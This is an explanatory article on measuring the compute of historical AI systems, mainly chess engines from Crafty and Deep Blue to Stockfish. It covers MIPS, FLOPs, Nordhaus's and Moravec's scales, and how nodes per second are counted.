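# Measuring the compute of historical AI systems without relying on hardware speed

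## What is being measured, and why processor speed is not enough

The compute of an AI system is the amount of computational work it does, not how fast a machine does it. Historians and forecasters of artificial intelligence estimate the compute of systems built decades ago to compare them with later ones. Old records seldom include this figure. They list a processor and its clock rate, the number of basic time steps (cycles) it runs through each second. Clock rate is not enough to determine compute, because processors from different decades do very different amounts of work per cycle. Most of the evidence on how to estimate the compute of old systems comes from chess programs, or engines, because people have rated their playing strength for decades.

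Neither clock speed nor positions searched per second measures how much more computation a modern chess engine does than one from 1997. In Corbit, Hyatt and Dailey's 2010 forum thread *harware vs software advances*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, recalled that it searched about 75,000 positions a second on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro. Stockfish 18 (2026), the latest version of a free engine that dominates computer championships, searches over 500 million a second on the highest-end hardware, according to its developers. That is about 6,700 times Crafty's rate, but the ratio between the clock rates is under 30, even for a fast desktop chip. The clock ratio leaves out the modern processor's extra cores and the extra work it does per cycle, and the ratio of positions wrongly assumes that both programs do the same amount of work on each position.

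### Work, speed and two kinds of compute

Work is speed multiplied by time. If Crafty searches 75,000 positions a second and spends three minutes on a move, it searches 75,000 × 180 = 13.5 million positions. At 500 million positions a second, the same search takes 0.027 seconds. A slow machine can therefore do as much work as a fast one if it runs for longer, so calculating the work requires both the speed and the running time.

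Running compute is the work a finished system does to produce an output, such as one chess move. Training compute is the work of fitting a learning system to data, which is done once, before anyone uses the system. Stockfish requires both, because it evaluates positions with an NNUE, a small neural network designed for ordinary processors. Its developers trained the network for Stockfish 19 (2026) on hundreds of billions of positions, and running the engine repeats none of that work. A typical 1997 engine evaluated positions with a formula that programmers wrote by hand, so almost all of its compute was running compute. Comparing only the work per move therefore leaves out the compute used to train the modern network.

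Endgame tables raise the same difficulty, although they involve no learning. They list the result of perfect play for every position with few pieces, and the tables for up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. An engine needs very little computation to look up an entry, but generating the tables took an extreme amount.

### How an engine chooses a move

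An engine represents the board, generates legal moves, evaluates positions by giving each a number, and searches ahead. The search tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on to some depth, which programmers count in half-moves, or plies. It evaluates the positions at the end of these lines and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. Each position the search visits is a node, though every engine has its own rule for counting nodes.

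A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so a full search becomes impossible after a few plies. Alpha-beta search discards moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the first move guarantees a score of 3. If the engine finds a reply that limits the second move to 2, it drops that move without examining the other replies. According to Regan, these cutoffs reduce the growth in work to a factor of about 6 per extra ply. Modern engines also search unpromising moves less deeply or skip them, at the risk of missing a good one. The Stockfish developers put the factor at about 1.5 for version 15.1 at high depths. Two engines that both report a depth of 20 may therefore have done very different amounts of work.

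Engines search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on until their time runs out. They store results in a hash table, a block of memory, so they don't have to repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. The time control sets how long they can search. For example, "40/15" means 40 moves in 15 minutes, an average of 22.5 seconds a move.

Elo ratings measure the strength of the resulting play. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the formula predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½:

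expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In April 1995 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, SSDF (1995), rated the program Genius 3.0 at 2439 on a 90 MHz Pentium and at 2368 on an older 486 processor. The 71-point difference gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−71/400)), or about 0.60, so the copy on the Pentium should take about 60 points from 100 games against the copy on the 486. The margins of error were roughly 50 points for the Pentium rating and 32 for the 486 rating, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

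The formula can also be inverted to convert a score *p* into a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1−p)). For example, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws gives a score of 0.585 and a difference of about 60 points. Only rating differences have meaning, and only within one pool of opponents under similar conditions, so a rating of 2400 on one list may not represent the same strength as 2400 on another.

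### Why speed ratings mislead

Clock rate is a fair guide to performance within a single processor design, but not between designs. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026), a study of standard test programs on a recent Intel desktop chip, found that performance rose in proportion to the clock between 5.7 and 6.0 GHz. In the late 1990s, the makers of the chess program REBEL ran a computer benchmark, collecting timings from users who had all run the same three searches to a fixed depth. On the third position, a 200 MHz Pentium took 4 minutes 38 seconds, a 166 MHz Pentium MMX took 3:30, and a 200 MHz AMD K6 took 2:23. Two 300 MHz Intel chips differed even more, with the Celeron 300 taking 4:47 and the Celeron 300A taking 1:50. The 300A had a second-level cache, a block of fast memory on the chip, which the 300 lacked.

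The instructions that a processor offers matter as much. In one of jia.je's tests, Stockfish searched six positions with its neural network, always on one core at 5.7 GHz. Compiled to run on any processor in the family, the program took 77 seconds and executed 1,342 billion instructions. Compiled for the exact chip, it took 32 seconds and executed 447 billion. Wider instructions, which handle more numbers at once, alone cut the time to 50 seconds. The further drop to 32 came mainly from an instruction that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the products, which is the main operation in the network's inner loop. Without it, the processor must first convert each number to 16 bits. The gain also depended on the program, since compiling for the exact chip saved only 4 seconds out of 47 when Stockfish searched the same positions with its older hand-written evaluation.

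Word length, the number of bits a processor handles at once, has a similar effect. Many engines store the board as 64-bit numbers with one bit for each square, and a 64-bit processor can update a rook's possible moves in two cycles. The Pentium was a 32-bit processor and had to handle such numbers in halves. But Don Dailey, who wrote the engine Komodo, argued in the thread with Hyatt that a whole 64-bit program loses far less than half its speed on 32-bit hardware.

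The amount of memory can change how well a chess engine plays, even when processor speed stays the same. In tests reported in Stockfish's *Useful data*, the engine lost about 48 Elo points when its developers cut the hash table from 64 megabytes to 1. With four times as much search time, it lost 95 points when they cut the table from 256 megabytes to 1, since a longer search has more results to store.

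Performance does not rise in proportion to the number of cores either. In another of these tests, eight threads (streams of work that run at the same time) gained Stockfish 179 Elo points over one thread, whereas eight times the thinking time on one thread gained 218. Other software often gains even less from extra threads. In *SPEC CPU2026*, Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran a set of multi-threaded test programs on two Intel processors and found that 40 threads gave an average speed-up of only 17 to 18 times.

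Advertised peak speeds, often given in FLOP/s (floating-point arithmetic operations per second), apply only to a machine that is never idle and is doing the kind of arithmetic it does fastest. Real programs run well below these speeds. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), when estimating training compute from hardware and training time, often had to assume that the graphics processors (GPUs) had run at 10% of their peak. The chess engine Stockfish gains nothing from a GPU during play, however high the GPU's peak speed, because it needs the value of one position in under a microsecond before it can choose where to search next, and GPUs are efficient only on large batches.

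The measured speed gap between two computers can depend heavily on how well the program suits each machine. Hyatt's earlier chess engine, Cray Blitz, searched 7 million positions a second in 1994 on a Cray with 32 processors. On a PC of the time it searched only about 100, because he had written it around the Cray's vector instructions, which process whole rows of numbers at once. Measured with Cray Blitz, the Cray was 70,000 times as fast as a PC. But Crafty, which he wrote for ordinary processors, searched 30,000 positions a second on a 133 MHz Pentium in 1995, and compared with that figure the Cray was only about 230 times as fast. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had part of its program built into its chess chips. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. These chips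 can't run a general test program, so they have no general speed rating.

Price is no better as a substitute. It depends on the year, the market and parts a chess program may never use. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) proposes experiments with old and new engines and warns against matching a very expensive old machine with a cheap modern one.

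### Three questions that people confuse

The quantity to measure is how much work the old system did for each move, counted in positions examined or arithmetic operations. That amount is a fact about the past, so it doesn't depend on later machines.

Measuring how well an old system would perform with more computation requires running the program. The two ratings of Genius 3.0 are a small example, since the same program differed by 71 points on two processors. The ratings do not show how many operations Genius performed on either processor, and they are weak evidence of how much it would gain from a machine a thousand times as fast.

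Measuring how much of the later progress came from hardware requires comparing two programs and two machines, but historically both tended to change at once. In 2008 the top rating on the Swedish list jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* traces the jump to the testers moving some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as a new version of the engine Rybka took the lead. Other rating lists kept their hardware and also jumped, by roughly 120 points less, so both causes probably contributed. An experiment that Regan cites separated them more cleanly. A current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast, so better software more than made up for the slower hardware, at least at that level of play.

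Even with good measurements, the split between hardware and software progress depends on how changes are classified. Hyatt and Dailey disagreed by a factor of ten about how much PC hardware had improved between 1995 and 2010. Dailey estimated about 100 times, by timing one old program on one core of each machine. Hyatt said nearly 1,000, by comparing Crafty's 30,000 positions a second in 1995 with an average of about 27 million on an eight-core machine. Dividing Hyatt's figure by eight removes most of the disagreement. The rest is about changes that programmers make purely to exploit new hardware, which Hyatt counted as hardware progress and Dailey counted as software progress. Christiano puts these changes in a third category, separate from better software and bigger computers.

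AI forecasters want to separate hardware progress from software progress because the two may grow at different rates. If better software accounts for much of past progress, a large increase in research, including research by AI systems, could speed up progress even without faster chips. Readers of Christiano's post objected that chess is unusual, with a long history of small, game-specific improvements. He replied that similar returns to research across several fields would still be evidence about AI. Chess alone is not conclusive, but few other fields have such long and consistent records of performance.

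### What "hardware-independent" can mean

One meaning of hardware independence is that a count comes out the same on any machine. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that publishes test programs for processors, has turned Stockfish into such a test. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the program searches fixed positions to a fixed depth, and its output, which includes the number of positions searched, must match a supplied answer. SPEC allows only one active thread. With several threads, the order of events varies from run to run, so the search takes a different path and the count changes even on the same computer. Counts of machine instructions are not hardware-independent in this sense, as shown by their fall from 1,342 billion to 447 billion for the same searches.

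The other meaning is a time converted to its equivalent on one agreed machine. SPEC scores a computer by dividing the time a program takes on a reference machine by the time it takes on the computer under test. The reference machine, a server with a 3.0 GHz Ampere processor, takes about 1,260 seconds to run the Stockfish test, according to SPEC (2026). The desktop chip in jia.je's study took 196 seconds, a score of 6.4, so one second on it is equivalent to 6.4 seconds on the reference machine. Compiling Stockfish for that exact chip cut the time to 105 seconds and raised the score to 12. The two machines' clock rates differ by a factor of only 1.9. Anyone who quotes a time in reference-machine seconds therefore has to name the program used for the conversion and say how it was compiled.

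## What counts as one operation

Counting operations instead of seconds removes the need for a reference machine, but it requires deciding what one operation is. Several units are in use, and the same work can count as millions of operations in one unit and zero in another.

### Four units for the same work

A machine instruction is a single order to a processor, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. Processors differ in the instructions they offer. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) puts the number at 200 to 400 for designs with complex instruction sets and 30 to 50 for designs with reduced ones. An arithmetic operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, however many instructions the processor needs for it.

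A FLOP is an arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, which computers store as digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³. Chess engines of the 1990s worked mostly with whole numbers, so their FLOP count stayed close to zero however long they searched. A standard operation is an average over a fixed mixture of operations. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* takes a version from Nordhaus's early work in which the mixture consists of additions and multiplications.

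The table below gives counts for four small tasks. It leaves out the instructions that fetch and store numbers, except in the last row, where fetching is the whole task.

| Task | Operations | Instructions, 8-bit processor | Instructions, 64-bit processor | Instructions, 64-bit processor with 256-bit vectors | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a rook's possible moves | 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
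| Add 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiply two 100 × 100 tables of floating-point numbers | 2,000,000 | hundreds of millions | 2,000,000 | 250,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Look up an 8-bit score in memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rook update uses a method Regan describes. The engine marks the squares a rook can reach along a row as 1s in a 64-bit number. When a friendly piece lands to the rook's right, the engine subtracts 1 from the number for that piece's square. It then combines the result with the rook's number using AND, which keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one. An 8-bit processor handles each number in eight pieces, so it needs eight subtractions and eight ANDs. Counting the 1s in a 64-bit number takes one instruction on newer processors and about a dozen on older ones.

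Vector instructions reduce the instruction count without reducing the amount of arithmetic. One 256-bit instruction adds 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers at once. Vector instructions account for most of the fall in Stockfish's count from 1,342 billion to 447 billion instructions.

Floating-point counts also depend on a convention. Multiplying an *m* × *k* table by a *k* × *n* table takes about *mnk* multiplications and *mnk* additions. Many processors multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in one step, which some papers count as one operation. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to counting arithmetic, explains that chip makers count it as two, so two papers' counts for the same work can differ by a factor of two. Counting instructions instead of FLOPs makes a much larger difference on typical 8-bit processors, which have no floating-point instructions and need a hundred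 or more simple ones for each FLOP.

As with endgame tables, the operation count for a lookup leaves out the work of producing the stored answer. An engine that looks up a score therefore has a lower arithmetic count than one that calculates the same score.

### How MIPS became a comparison with one computer

MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, began as a simple rate. A computer that executes 10 million instructions in 2 seconds runs at 5 MIPS. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an early draft of his 2007 paper, Nordhaus objects that this rate ignores the length of the numbers and the kind of instruction. He compares using it to judging a car by its engine's revolutions per minute.

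Peak rates are even less informative. *MIPS MOPS and Other FLOPS*, a textbook supplement, compares two processors sold in 1991. Judging by peak rates, a computer with the i860 should have been more than five times as fast as one with the R3000, but the R3000 machine was about 15% faster on SPEC's test programs.

One remedy was to define MIPS relative to a reference computer. By convention, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation, is a 1 MIPS machine. Testers ran Dhrystone, a short benchmark from 1984, on another computer and divided its score by the VAX's score of 1,758. A score of 175,800 therefore meant 100 MIPS, regardless of how many instructions the computer had executed.

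The VAX probably executed fewer than a million of its own instructions per second. In an online discussion of old computers, a contributor named Antonio accepted a figure of about half a million. He added that the VAX had roughly the same Dhrystone score as an IBM System/370 158, which apparently did execute a million. This is hearsay, but it fits the design of the VAX, whose complex instructions each did a lot. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, points out that computers with reduced instruction sets must execute more instructions than a VAX to do the same work. A MIPS rating from Dhrystone is therefore a multiple of the VAX's speed on one program, and converting it into a count of the rated computer's own instructions requires more data.

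### Moravec's and Nordhaus's scales

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used MIPS to compare 150 computers and calculators built between 1900 and 1997. Many of them could not run Dhrystone or any other modern program. Moravec had proposed a formula for such machines in an earlier book. It treats computing as the production of information, and Nordhaus gives it as:

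computer power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

Memory and word length are in bits, and times are in seconds. The top line estimates how much information one operation delivers. The bottom line is the average time for an operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

Nordhaus set his scale so that a person with pencil and paper has a power of 1. As a rough guide, this person adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80, so the average operation takes (7 × 7 + 80)/8 = 16.1 seconds. A five-digit number is about 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus lists 3.3 bits of memory for manual calculation, which is one decimal digit. The numerator is therefore 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0, and 16.0/16.1 is almost exactly 1. The VAX has a power of about 150 million on the same scale.

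The formula is useful because its inputs are available for almost every computer since 1940. But a program that only adds and multiplies is a poor model of a chess engine, which spends much of its time comparing numbers, moving them around and choosing what to do next. The formula also gives the same credit for longer words whatever the program does. For a machine with a million bits of memory, doubling the word length from 32 to 64 bits raises the numerator by 38%, from about 42 to 58. In practice, 64-bit words halve the number of instructions for the rook update but make no difference when adding 8-bit numbers one pair at a time.

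Nordhaus used several measures to cover 253 devices. For the earliest machines he used addition time, and if a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition. From the Second World War to about 1975 he used an index by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which combined word length, memory, calculation time, and input and output time. Knight had measured the mix of operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. According to Nordhaus's 2002 draft, Knight's data have disappeared, so the index's weights are hard to check.

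For recent machines, Nordhaus used benchmark programs, including SPEC's 2000 collection. Its whole-number tests include chess, file compression and word processing, and its floating-point tests include crash simulation and face recognition. He linked the results to earlier ones by comparing each computer with a benchmark machine. The resulting index rises by a factor of about 2 trillion between manual calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006. Because the tasks change from adding columns of figures to simulating car crashes, this factor does not compare counts of the same operation. The index remains useful to economists, and Nordhaus shared his data with Coyle and Hampton (2023) for a study of progress in computing.

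The errors are tolerable for a trend over 150 years but large for a single machine. Estimates for calculators and computers from before 1945 differ by up to a factor of three. Even around 2000, estimates depended on the choice of benchmark. In a 2001 draft, Nordhaus derives 1.77 MIPS per megahertz from SPEC's programs and 2.3 from Dhrystone, so a 1,000 MHz processor would rate either 1,770 or 2,300 MIPS.

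The drafts also have a larger inconsistency in how they define the unit. The 2002 draft describes one unit as the ability to add twenty 32-bit numbers a second, and equates a million units with the VAX. A VAX would then add 20 million numbers a second, but the 2001 draft puts its actual speed at between 0.5 and 2 million, which is 10 to 40 times lower. The VAX comparison is the safer definition because Dhrystone ratings depend on it directly. Multiplying a historical MIPS figure by twenty to estimate additions will probably overstate them by at least a factor of ten.

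Such errors also affect estimates in chess history. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* replaced published MIPS ratings with measured search speeds, and the estimated gap between hardware and software shrank from 15 years to about 10.

### Converting Deep Blue to ordinary instructions

Moravec also gave MIPS ratings to things that do not execute instructions, by estimating how fast a general-purpose computer would have to be to imitate them. The human retina seems to detect edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so he rated the retina at 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. He rated Deep Blue the same way.

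The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 chess chips attached to an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors. In a typical 12-ply search, the processors handled the first eight plies in software and the chips searched the last four. The number of positions grows so fast with depth that the software visited less than 1% of them. Each chip took about ten clock cycles of 40 to 50 nanoseconds per position, so it could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together, the chips could in theory have searched about a billion positions a second, but the system sustained only 200 million. Hsu estimated that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but his team worked on its chess knowledge instead.

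A chip needed so few cycles because it did many things at once. Its move generator had a circuit for each of the 64 squares, and these circuits worked out all the possible moves together, even though the chip needed only one at a time. An ordinary program would waste a lot of time doing this. To avoid repeating moves, software would also store a record of those it had already searched, because looking up the record is faster than reconstructing it. On the chip, reconstructing the record from the last move was about as fast as looking it up and took up less space.

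The chip's own cycles are therefore not comparable with a PC's instructions. The usual conversion estimates what a general-purpose computer would need for the same positions:

equivalent instructions per second = positions per second × instructions per position

The number of positions is fairly secure, but estimates of the instructions per position vary by a factor of four. *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu's slides for a 1998 talk, rates a chip at 25 to 100 billion general-purpose instructions a second. Dividing by 2.5 million positions a second gives 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position. David Fotland, a programmer who was in the audience, reported about 10,000 in *Deep Blue chip talk* (1998). Hsu's 1999 paper says "up to 40,000" and then uses 40,000 as the average. Moravec used 16,000, which he gave as the average for chess programs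 on ordinary computers.

| Estimate | Instructions per position | Equivalent per second at 200 million positions | Equivalent per three-minute move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fotland | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Moravec | 16,000 | 3.2 trillion | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hsu | 40,000 | 8 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Moravec rounded his result to 3 million MIPS. He also wrote, incorrectly, that the machine had 256 chips, but this does not affect the calculation, which starts from the speed of the whole system. Using the peak speed would be a more serious error. A billion positions a second at 40,000 instructions each gives 40 trillion instructions a second, five times what Deep Blue sustained even on the highest estimate of instructions per position.

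The figure of 40,000 is probably too high as an average. Deep Blue's chips had a fast evaluation that took one cycle and a slow one that took 11 and covered features such as pawn structure and king safety. At realistic search depths, only about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation, and a program on an ordinary computer could also skip it for the rest. If, for illustration, the slow evaluation accounted for 30,000 of the 40,000 instructions, the average would be 10,000 + 0.15 × 30,000 = 14,500, which is close to Moravec's figure.

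Some test games in early 1997 imply a much lower figure. A hardware bug and a reduced clock rate had slowed a single chip to 7–14% of its normal speed, which Hsu says was about the search speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The program must therefore have searched roughly 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second, or one every 500 to 1,300 processor cycles. A Pentium Pro can complete at most three instructions per cycle, so each position took no more than about 4,000 instructions. At that rate, searching 200 million positions a second would take at most 0.8 trillion instructions a second.

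But the commercial programs had an easier task. The slowed chip won all ten games it played against two of them, and Hsu inferred that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. Since the search speeds were similar, much of the advantage presumably came from the chip's more detailed evaluation. Ten games is a small sample, and Hsu had designed the evaluation partly to avoid weaknesses typical of computers, so the result doesn't show how much more computation the chip did per position. It does suggest that a fast PC program's instruction count is too low an estimate for reproducing Deep Blue's search. A reasonable estimate is 2 to 8 trillion instructions a second, more likely in the lower half of that range.

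Deep Blue's floating-point rating is about 180 to 700 times lower than the chess equivalents in the table, although a FLOP and an instruction are different units, so the ratio has no precise meaning. *SP P2SC 120 MHz*, the machine's entry in the TOP500 list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, gives 11.38 billion FLOP/s on Linpack, a program that solves large sets of linear equations, against a theoretical peak of 15.36 billion. The entry lists 32 processors rather than Hsu's 30, and ranks the machine 259th in June 1997, the month after it beat Kasparov. Linpack used only the ordinary processors, since the chess chips could not do floating-point arithmetic. Moravec put the machine's general-purpose power at 1,000 MIPS, 3,000 times less than its power at chess.

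The Linpack rating is suitable for estimating the arithmetic available for a physics simulation. Estimating how large a general-purpose computer would have been needed to replace Deep Blue requires the chess conversion and the assumed number of instructions per position.

### When twice the count means twice the work

In the discussion below *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano accepts that positions per move may be the wrong measure of compute. He asks only that work be linear in whatever replaces it, so that a search with twice the count takes twice as much work. Otherwise, knowing that one engine needs a tenth of another's operations does not establish how much less work it takes to run.

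Instruction counts are usually roughly proportional to running time when the same program does more of the same work on the same computer. If an engine searches 20 similar positions instead of 10, both its instructions and its running time roughly double. The relationship weakens when the mix of operations changes. Nordhaus's clerk takes 700 seconds to do 100 additions and 8,000 seconds to do 100 multiplications, but a plain count gives 100 in both cases. Counting each multiplication as about 11 additions would correct for this difference, but the right weight is different for a computer with a fast multiplier.

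Changing how a program is compiled can have the same effect. In jia.je's test, the general version of Stockfish executed three times as many instructions as the version compiled for the exact chip, but took only 2.4 times as long. At 5.7 GHz, that is about 3.1 instructions per cycle for the general version and 2.5 for the specialized one. On average, each instruction in the specialized version did more work and took about 25% longer.

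Memory delays can weaken the relationship between instruction count and running time even more. A processor takes much longer to fetch data from main memory than from its cache. Suppose a program executes a billion instructions at three per cycle, which takes a third of a billion cycles. If 1% of those instructions each wait 300 cycles for main memory, the waiting adds 3 billion cycles and the program takes ten times as long. Modern processors hide some of this delay by doing other work in the meantime, but the delay doesn't change the instruction count.

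The number of positions searched can be a poor guide to the running time of a long chess search because of the hash table. Lookups are fast while the table fits in the cache. Once the table outgrows the cache, more lookups have to wait for main memory, so doubling the number of positions can more than double the time. FLOP counts have a similar weakness in neural networks, where some steps involve little arithmetic but take up much of the running time because they move so much data.

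Communication between processors causes delays too. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine CM-2 with 4,096 small processors. The program had to line up two grids of data repeatedly, and in half a dozen attempts he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from the machine. His desktop workstation provided 20 MIPS. The combined speed of the 4,096 processors would have been far higher than the speed his program achieved.

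Memory size also needs separate treatment, because it can change the result of a search as well as its speed. Christiano therefore wanted to test old and new engines with both the old and the new amount of memory at each number of positions per move. Moravec observed that memory and speed had grown together throughout the history of computing, at roughly one megabyte per MIPS. A 1 MIPS computer with one megabyte does as many operations in 1,000 seconds as a 1,000 MIPS computer does in one second. But the faster computer would typically have 1,000 megabytes, so an engine on it could use a far larger hash table.

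## Nodes, and what nodes per second can show

Chess programmers usually count nodes rather than instructions, because an engine can keep that count with a line or two of code and display it during the search. Records of old engines therefore often give nodes per second (NPS) even when they give no other measure of work.

### What a node is

A search tree consists of positions and the moves that connect them. In AndrewShort's forum thread *definition of a node*, Hyatt defines a node as a position, so an engine reaches a new node every time it makes a move and updates its record of the board.

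In Kappler's 1997 thread *nodes per second*, Hyatt described the usual way to count nodes. The engine adds one to a counter each time it enters a search function. Most engines have two such functions. The main search tries the legal moves down to the chosen depth. The quiescence search then tries only captures (and, in some engines, checks) until the position is quiet enough to evaluate. Without it, an engine might stop searching just after its queen takes a pawn, without considering that the opponent can take the queen.

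This count includes repeats, because each deeper search visits the early positions again. It leaves out positions the engine skipped because of a cutoff or a hash-table entry. Kappler thought skipped positions should count, since skipping them makes a search efficient. Hyatt answered that he had no way to count them. When the hash table supplies a result, the engine has not generated the moves in that position or searched the tree below it.

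### Three counting rules and their distortions

Programmers have also counted calls to the evaluation function, or moves made. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Nodes per Second* names a weakness in each rule.

Pruning distorts a count of search calls. If an engine enters the search function, adds one to the counter and immediately finds that it can drop the position, that node takes very little computation. The more such nodes a search contains, the higher its NPS. Quiescence nodes are also quick to process. In Hensel's thread *searching*, the programmer of the engine Thinker reported that it called its quiescence function 280 times as often as its main search function, but spent less time in it (3.2% of the total against 5.1%). An average call to the main search therefore took about 440 times as long. He warned that adding checks to the quiescence search can raise NPS a great deal because it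 adds quick nodes.

Counting evaluations avoids some of this, because pruned moves and hash-table hits normally never reach the evaluation function. But some engines evaluate only in the quiescence search, while others also evaluate interior positions, from which the main search continues. Hyatt objected in Kappler's thread that Crafty skipped the evaluation when a position was already so good or so bad that the result could not matter. How often an engine can do this depends on the range of scores its evaluation can produce, so the count would differ for every program.

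Illegal moves distort a count of moves made. Many engines generate moves that follow the rules for each piece but may leave the king in check, then make each move to test it and take it back if it is illegal. AndrewShort's engine counted these illegal moves, and an engine that generates only legal moves has none to count. Other engines make moves just to look up the resulting positions in the hash table. H. G. Muller, who wrote the engine Joker, pointed out in rfadden's thread *What is the Ideal Output for Understanding a Chess Engine?* that counting moves made makes an engine that makes moves in vain look faster than one that rejects them beforehand, although it is slower.

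A small tree shows how far the rules can diverge. An engine searches two plies deep from a position with three moves, A, B and C:

- It makes A, then tries the replies a1 and a2 and evaluates both. After a2 there is one capture, x, which the quiescence search also makes and evaluates.
- It makes B, then the reply b1, and finds the value of b1 in the hash table. It makes and evaluates b2, which refutes B, so it never tries b3.
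- It makes C, discovers that C leaves its king in check, and takes it back.

| Counting rule | What it counts | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the main search only | start, A, B | 3 |
| Evaluations, in the quiescence search only | a1, a2, x, b2 | 4 |
| Evaluations, including interior positions | start, A, B, a1, a2, x, b2 | 7 |
| Legal moves made | A, a1, a2, x, B, b1, b2 | 7 |
| All moves made | the same moves and C | 8 |
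| Calls to either search function | start, A, a1, a2, x, B, b1, b2 | 8 |
| Calls to either function, final positions entering both | the same, with a1, a2, b1 and b2 twice | 12 |

The double counting in the last row is a common accident. Some engines call the main search at depth zero, which passes the position straight to the quiescence search, and both functions add to the counter. One programmer in AndrewShort's thread admitted that his engine did this. In a smaller variation, Joker checks the hash table before it makes a move, so it would not count b1 at all. If the whole search took 10 microseconds, the engine could report anything from 300,000 to 1.2 million NPS for the same work.

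Real engines have varied in similar ways, sometimes on purpose. Vincent Diepeveen, who wrote the engine Diep, estimated in Hensel's thread that Hyatt's rule would raise Diep's figure by up to 50% in some positions. He also said that Junior counted moves it had skipped, that Tiger counted only part of its search, and that the makers of Fritz kept their true figure secret for years. This is a competitor's account. The evidence is better for Rybka, whose displayed count bore little relation to its search. rfadden altered the program file of Rybka 1.0 Beta so that it counted moves made, and got roughly 750,000 a second on a 2 GHz Athlon XP. Hyatt advised in 1997 that node counts from different programs should agree to within an order of magnitude once they run into the millions.

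### One engine on two machines

These differences don't matter when the same version of one engine runs on both computers, because the counting rule and the work per node are the same. If the engine searches 2 million nodes per second on one computer and 6 million on the other, the second computer is three times as fast for this program. ChessBase's *What engines calculate* (2018), an explanation for chess players, says that nodes per second can be used to compare computers only if the engine is the same.

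The test conditions also have to match. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* advises closing all other programs and running the speed test at least 20 times, since a difference of 0.3% may be noise. Letting the operating system allocate memory in larger blocks typically raises Stockfish's NPS by 5–10%, and by up to 30% in some measurements.

The choice of positions can matter more than that. The version of Fritz on ChessBase's website ran at 1 to 2.5 million NPS, depending on the type of position. One reason is that the same program can do different amounts of work per node in different positions. For example, the version of Stockfish in SPEC's collection first quickly estimates who is ahead. It then runs its neural network if the game is close, or its older hand-written evaluation if one side is clearly winning. Testers therefore use a fixed set of positions, such as the one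 built into Stockfish's bench command.

Extra threads raise nodes per second by more than they improve the search, partly because threads repeat one another's work. Stockfish's developers measured this by giving each player a fixed number of nodes instead of a fixed time. With 64 threads, the engine needed about twice as many nodes to play as well as it did with one. The loss was smaller in longer searches, and the developers extrapolate that efficiency could reach 80% or more at championship time controls, even with over 300 threads. The extra nodes are real computation, so they count toward the machine's total work, but not toward the amount of search a single-threaded engine would need to play as well.

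Hyper-threading, which runs two threads on one core, similarly distorts nodes per second (NPS). Canbaz, who runs engine tournaments, reports that it raises NPS but that many engines played worse with it on.

Hash-table hits, by contrast, can make a node worth more, because a hit adds one to the count but can replace a search of thousands of positions. A million nodes can therefore cover more of the tree with a large table than with a small one. In rfadden's thread, Hyatt defended counting hits, arguing that the counter measures the effort of getting to a position, whatever happens there. A larger table does not always get the engine to a given depth sooner. SPEC notes that the extra stored information can cause Stockfish to extend some lines, which makes its play stronger on average.

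### Different engines and different versions

ChessBase calls an engine's nodes "thin" or "thick" depending on how much evaluation the engine does at each one. In Kappler's thread, Diepeveen described an experiment with very thin nodes. He stripped Diep down to its move generator and a very simple evaluation, and had it search every move without cutoffs. It reached 350,000 nodes a second on a 100 MHz Pentium. When he added alpha-beta cutoffs, a hash table and two other standard techniques for reducing the search, the speed fell by about two thirds, to about 115,000. Despite its lower NPS, this version would have looked much further ahead in the same time because of the cutoffs.

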